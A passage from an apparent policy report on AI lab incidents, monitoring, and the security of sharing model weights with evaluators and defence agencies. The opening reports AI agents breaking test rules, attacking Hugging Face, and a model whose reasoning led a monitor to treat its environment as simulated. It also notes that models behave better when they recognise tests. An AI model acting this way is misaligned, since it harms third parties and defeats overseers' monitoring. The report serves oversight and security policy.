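Requiring test tasks to be solvable addresses a cause the incidents had in common. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the puzzles the agents discussed while attacking Hugging Face. Some of AISI's instructions had also wrongly led an agent to conclude it could not succeed within the rules. Solvable tasks would help but would not prevent every incident, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed legitimately.

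OpenAI withdrew the research model from use and paused some of its training of newer models. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in tests and training where they can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August, a significant number of tests and training jobs were still on hold, waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems (OpenAI).

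OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company improved its monitors using knowledge of what had happened, and staff had already dismissed one alert in June. Anthropic found that a monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

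AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent immediately. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Later that month it set out the technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed, and published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. This is much broader access than the seven days OpenAI allowed, and the investigation could show whether Anthropic's staff also missed warnings.

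## Sharing model weights with safety and defence programmes

Logging, usage limits and account closures work only while a model stays on its provider's computers. Someone with a copy of the weights can alter the model and run it without the provider's knowledge. But some safety research requires more access than customers get, and defence agencies may want models on secret networks with no connection to the provider. Each copy made for these purposes adds another site to protect, much as each new laboratory that stores a pathogen does.

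### What each step of access allows

Outside access comes in three main steps:

- **Asking a hosted model questions.** The researcher sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the safety filters switched off. This is enough to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack and whether its safeguards hold up under pressure.
- **Inspecting the internals on the provider's machines.** The researcher sees some or all of the calculations behind an answer, and may be able to retrain the model. This can help to explain why the model behaves as it does, and show whether a little retraining would bring out a dangerous ability.
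- **Holding a copy of the weights.** The researcher can do all of this with their own tools, without the provider watching. They can also repeat an experiment years later, even if the provider has withdrawn the model.

The second step has become more valuable because a model's answers alone are now weaker evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, which would mislead a researcher who sees only its answers.

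*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares the risks of three levels of access to AI models. Its authors wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts. "Black-box" access covers questions and answers, "grey-box" access adds partial views of the internals and some retraining, and "white-box" access opens everything, including the weights and training data. The table shows part of the paper's matrix, which rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of threat.

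| Type of access | Theft of the model | Getting round safeguards | Using the model to do harm | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack is likely. Asking the model questions is rated high for getting round safeguards because people usually get round them that way, not because approved researchers are likely to try. It is rated medium for theft because someone can train an imitation on the model's answers without seeing the weights.

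Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and Google paid for the project. The matrix doesn't account for where the weights are kept. A researcher has white-box access whether they read the weights on a locked-down company computer or take them home on a disk, but taking them home creates a much larger risk of theft. The report's recommended controls include environments that nobody can export data from, which would rule out handing over a copy. The report doesn't cover access by government regulators.

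### Who holds weights and who has hosted access

The best-documented cases are the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring into their companies in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its first high-access arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It is unclear whether those tools let METR read the model weights. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels. Others, such as SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

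OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will spend four months inside the company.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. It can query versions of the model saved during that run and read records of its behaviour.
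- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse the internals of models in training.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's role is the clearest example of the second step, although its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. All four arrangements bring evaluators to OpenAI's systems rather than giving them a copy of the model to take away.

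Older arrangements are harder to classify. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had "provided" early checkpoints of its o3 model to outside assessors. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, so this could equally mean giving assessors a file or letting them send questions to that version.

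It is also unclear whether the British and US government institutes that test AI models have ever held a copy of a leading closed model. Hurel and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Neither fact shows who held the weights. AISI has tested models with their misuse filters off, but a provider can switch filters off on a model it hosts. Both institutes, like anyone else, can download open models, whose developers have published the weights.

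Defence and intelligence users are the most likely to need a copy of the weights on site. A network cut off from the internet cannot send requests to a company's ordinary servers, so the weights have to be stored inside it. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 on an isolated, classified cloud for US intelligence agencies. In January 2025 OpenAI announced a plan to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

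Even when a programme receives the weights, its analysts may have only hosted access, because a cloud company or a laboratory's computing staff can run the model for them. Nothing changes for the analysts, but the weights are now stored in one more place. Governments are unlikely to publish a full list of these places, so any count of holders based on public information will probably be too low.

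### How a leaked copy differs from a pathogen or an account

Someone who steals model weights can make a thousand identical copies in an afternoon and send them abroad, whereas someone who steals a pathogen has to keep it alive and grow more of it, and may fail at either.

Nobody can recall stolen copies of a model's weights. Closing an account, or even suspending the model for every user, would not stop anyone who already had the weights. A provider that discovers a flaw in its safeguards can fix it for every hosted user but not in the stolen copies.

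A thief can also permanently remove a model's safeguards by changing its weights, whereas a user who tricks a hosted model into ignoring its rules has to do it again in the next session. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers efficiently undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models by training it further. They also describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals whose creator claimed to have retrained an open model on data about malware.

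Weights are easier to guard than pathogens in one respect, because a thief needs them in bulk, as with plutonium. Part of a weights file is of little use, and the whole file is usually very large. If a file is two terabytes and the network lets only one megabyte a second leave the building, copying it out takes about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A network limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. The thief also needs expensive computers to run a large model, which is a serious obstacle for one angry employee but not much of one for a government.

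The best-known leak of model weights began when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023. Someone then published the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure. Meta didn't intend it, but whoever uploaded the weights did so deliberately, so the case also shows that one person in a large group of approved recipients can leak a model. Meta's distribution was much broader than sharing with two or three well-guarded institutes, and its controls were weak, so the leak is not evidence that such limited sharing would end the same way.

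### Ten holders

If ten institutions each hold a copy of a model's weights, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. Over five years it is about 39 per cent. The same calculation applies to people with access to pathogens, but a single leak of weights can make the model available to anyone, so a second leak of the same model adds little harm.

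The table changes the assumptions. All the figures are invented.

| Ten holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 9.6% |
| 1% each, with half of the risk from a flaw they all share | 5.4% |
| 1% each, with all of the risk from a shared flaw | 1% |
| 0.1% each, independent | 1.0% |
| Nine at 0.1% and one at 5%, independent | 5.9% |

If each holder's risk stays at 1 per cent, shared weaknesses lower the total chance of a leak. A flaw in storage software that all ten holders use would expose every copy at once, but that is no worse than losing one. In practice, a common supplier is also an attractive target and may add risk. If it adds a 2 per cent chance of a leak on top of the ten separate risks, the total rises to 11.4 per cent.

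The last row matters most for deciding who should receive a copy. The careless holder alone has a 5 per cent chance of a leak, and the nine excellent ones raise the total only to 5.9 per cent, so nearly all the risk comes from one institution. Assuming independence also understates the risk for such a group, because a determined attacker will look for the weakest member. Adding a poorly secured evaluator can therefore defeat the precautions taken by all the others.

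The risk from sharing weights is the amount that outside copies add to the developer's own risk of a leak, since the developer holds the weights too. If the developer has a 5 per cent yearly chance of a leak, ten outside holders at 1 per cent each raise the total to 14.1 per cent, but ten at 0.1 per cent each raise it only to 5.9 per cent. A government site with military-grade security might add very little to the risk from a company that thousands of employees enter every day. Nobody has published leak rates that would show whether such sites are that much safer.

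### Security levels since 2024

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal gangs and insiders;
4. most operations by the world's leading state hackers;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

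RAND judged that the top level would need much more investment. The levels are useful when sharing weights because they replace a vague promise of "good security" with a claim about which attackers the weights are protected against.

Developers adopted parts of this approach. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has used RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it designed them to defend against attackers such as criminal groups and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. It did not aim to protect against sophisticated insiders, although insiders with authorised access are the main worry when a company deliberately shares weights.

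Governments have been less specific. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. It also commits them to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to a model's internals where appropriate, but does not define that term. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access as of May 2026, and described decisions about it as ad hoc.

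Without a standard, a company can protect its own copy well and then send another to an institution that has never had to resist a foreign intelligence service. Hurel and colleagues suggest checking an evaluator's security before granting access. For weights, a sensible minimum would be that the recipient can stop the same attackers as the developer can. Few small non-profits could afford that, which is a strong argument for having them work on the developer's machines.

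### What a leak adds when open models are close behind

A leak matters less if anyone will soon be able to download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months when it released its V4 model that April. The LLaMA leak fits this pattern, since Meta published the weights of the model's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, less than six months after it first shared LLaMA.

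Suppose ten holders receive a new model on the day of its release, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a leak, and an equally capable open model appears four months later. The chance of a leak in that time is about 3.3 per cent. A leak would come two months before the open model on average, so sharing brings the ability forward by an average of about two days. With a 12-month lag, this rises to about 18 days. Tripling the lag multiplies the effect roughly ninefold because a leak has more time to happen and, on average, comes further ahead of the open model.

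This is a good reason not to treat every leak as a catastrophe. It is a weaker argument for relaxing controls, because the average of two days combines a 97 per cent chance of no effect with a small chance of losing months, and those months could be important in several cases:

- **When defenders are using the time to make repairs.** Developers have been slow to fix the vulnerabilities that Anthropic and its partners reported, so a leak of the model that found them would let attackers search for the same flaws while most were still open.
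- **When the leaked model has not been released.** The lag compares models that the public can use, but evaluators increasingly work with internal ones. If an internal model is six months ahead of the public ones, its leak could bring an ability forward by ten months.
- **When open models lag further behind in the dangerous skill.** A four-month gap in general ability could hide a gap of a year or more in biology or hacking.
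- **When the leak itself speeds up competitors.** Other developers could study the stolen model or train their own on its answers, and the next open model would then arrive sooner.

A four-month delay helps less with defences that take years to build, such as a vaccine against a new pathogen. It would still prevent any attack that would have happened in those months, but the country would be nearly as unprepared afterwards. Relying on secrecy to protect against such an attack would require a much longer lag than the current one.

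The short lag also reduces the benefit of sharing closed weights. Researchers can develop ways of reading a model's internals on an open model only a few months behind the best, without adding any risk of a leak. They need the closed model mainly to check claims about that particular model. Examining a closed model is most useful when its abilities are far ahead of any open one, but that is also when a leak would do the most damage.

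### Bringing researchers to the weights

Most of this research can be done without sending anyone a copy of the weights. A company can let researchers work in a sealed environment, record their sessions and set their logins to expire. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Arrangements like these leave the company as the only holder of the weights, but they also give it a lot of influence over its own examination.

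The table compares three of the arrangements. The details come from UA.News, Mowshowitz, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can use | Internal tools close to those of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, code and training data | A handful of models, with their unedited reasoning, and selected internal tests |
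| Who controls the details | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

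Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

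Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not have the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The article also notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

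Deeper access doesn't guarantee a fuller public report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, a much wider right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. Anthropic said the aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the removals, so readers at least know that they cannot check the conclusions for themselves.

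Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have company employees observe evaluators, and to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures would reduce the risk from insiders. But an observer would also learn what the evaluators suspect, and employees may be less frank when an observer is present.

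Giving evaluators the weights would solve only some of these problems. They could test in private, be sure that the company had not changed the model, and keep testing after the company wanted them to stop. But the company can restrict what evaluators publish, or let them publish freely, whether it gives them the weights or hosts them as visitors. Money can compromise evaluators in either case. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

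A copy of the weights would also leave out much of what evaluators need to know. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. OpenAI's staff dismissed an alert two weeks before that break-in, which studying the weights could not have revealed. For most safety evaluation, unrestricted access to people, records and internal systems is therefore more useful than a copy of the weights and adds much less risk.

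Research that has to be hidden from the developer is harder to accommodate. Several teams could share one copy of the model at a secure site run by neither the developer nor the evaluators. If each holder of a copy had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak, the combined chance would be about 2 per cent for the developer and the site, compared with 10.5 per cent for the developer and ten separate holders. A government institute could run the site, but a government that also buys the model for its armed forces would have reasons to want a favourable result.

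Not all defence users on isolated networks can use the model at the developer's site, so some copies of the weights will have to be sent to them. The number of sites holding copies can still be small, since one protected installation can give many users hosted access. An agency that asks for its own copy should have to explain why it cannot use an existing one.
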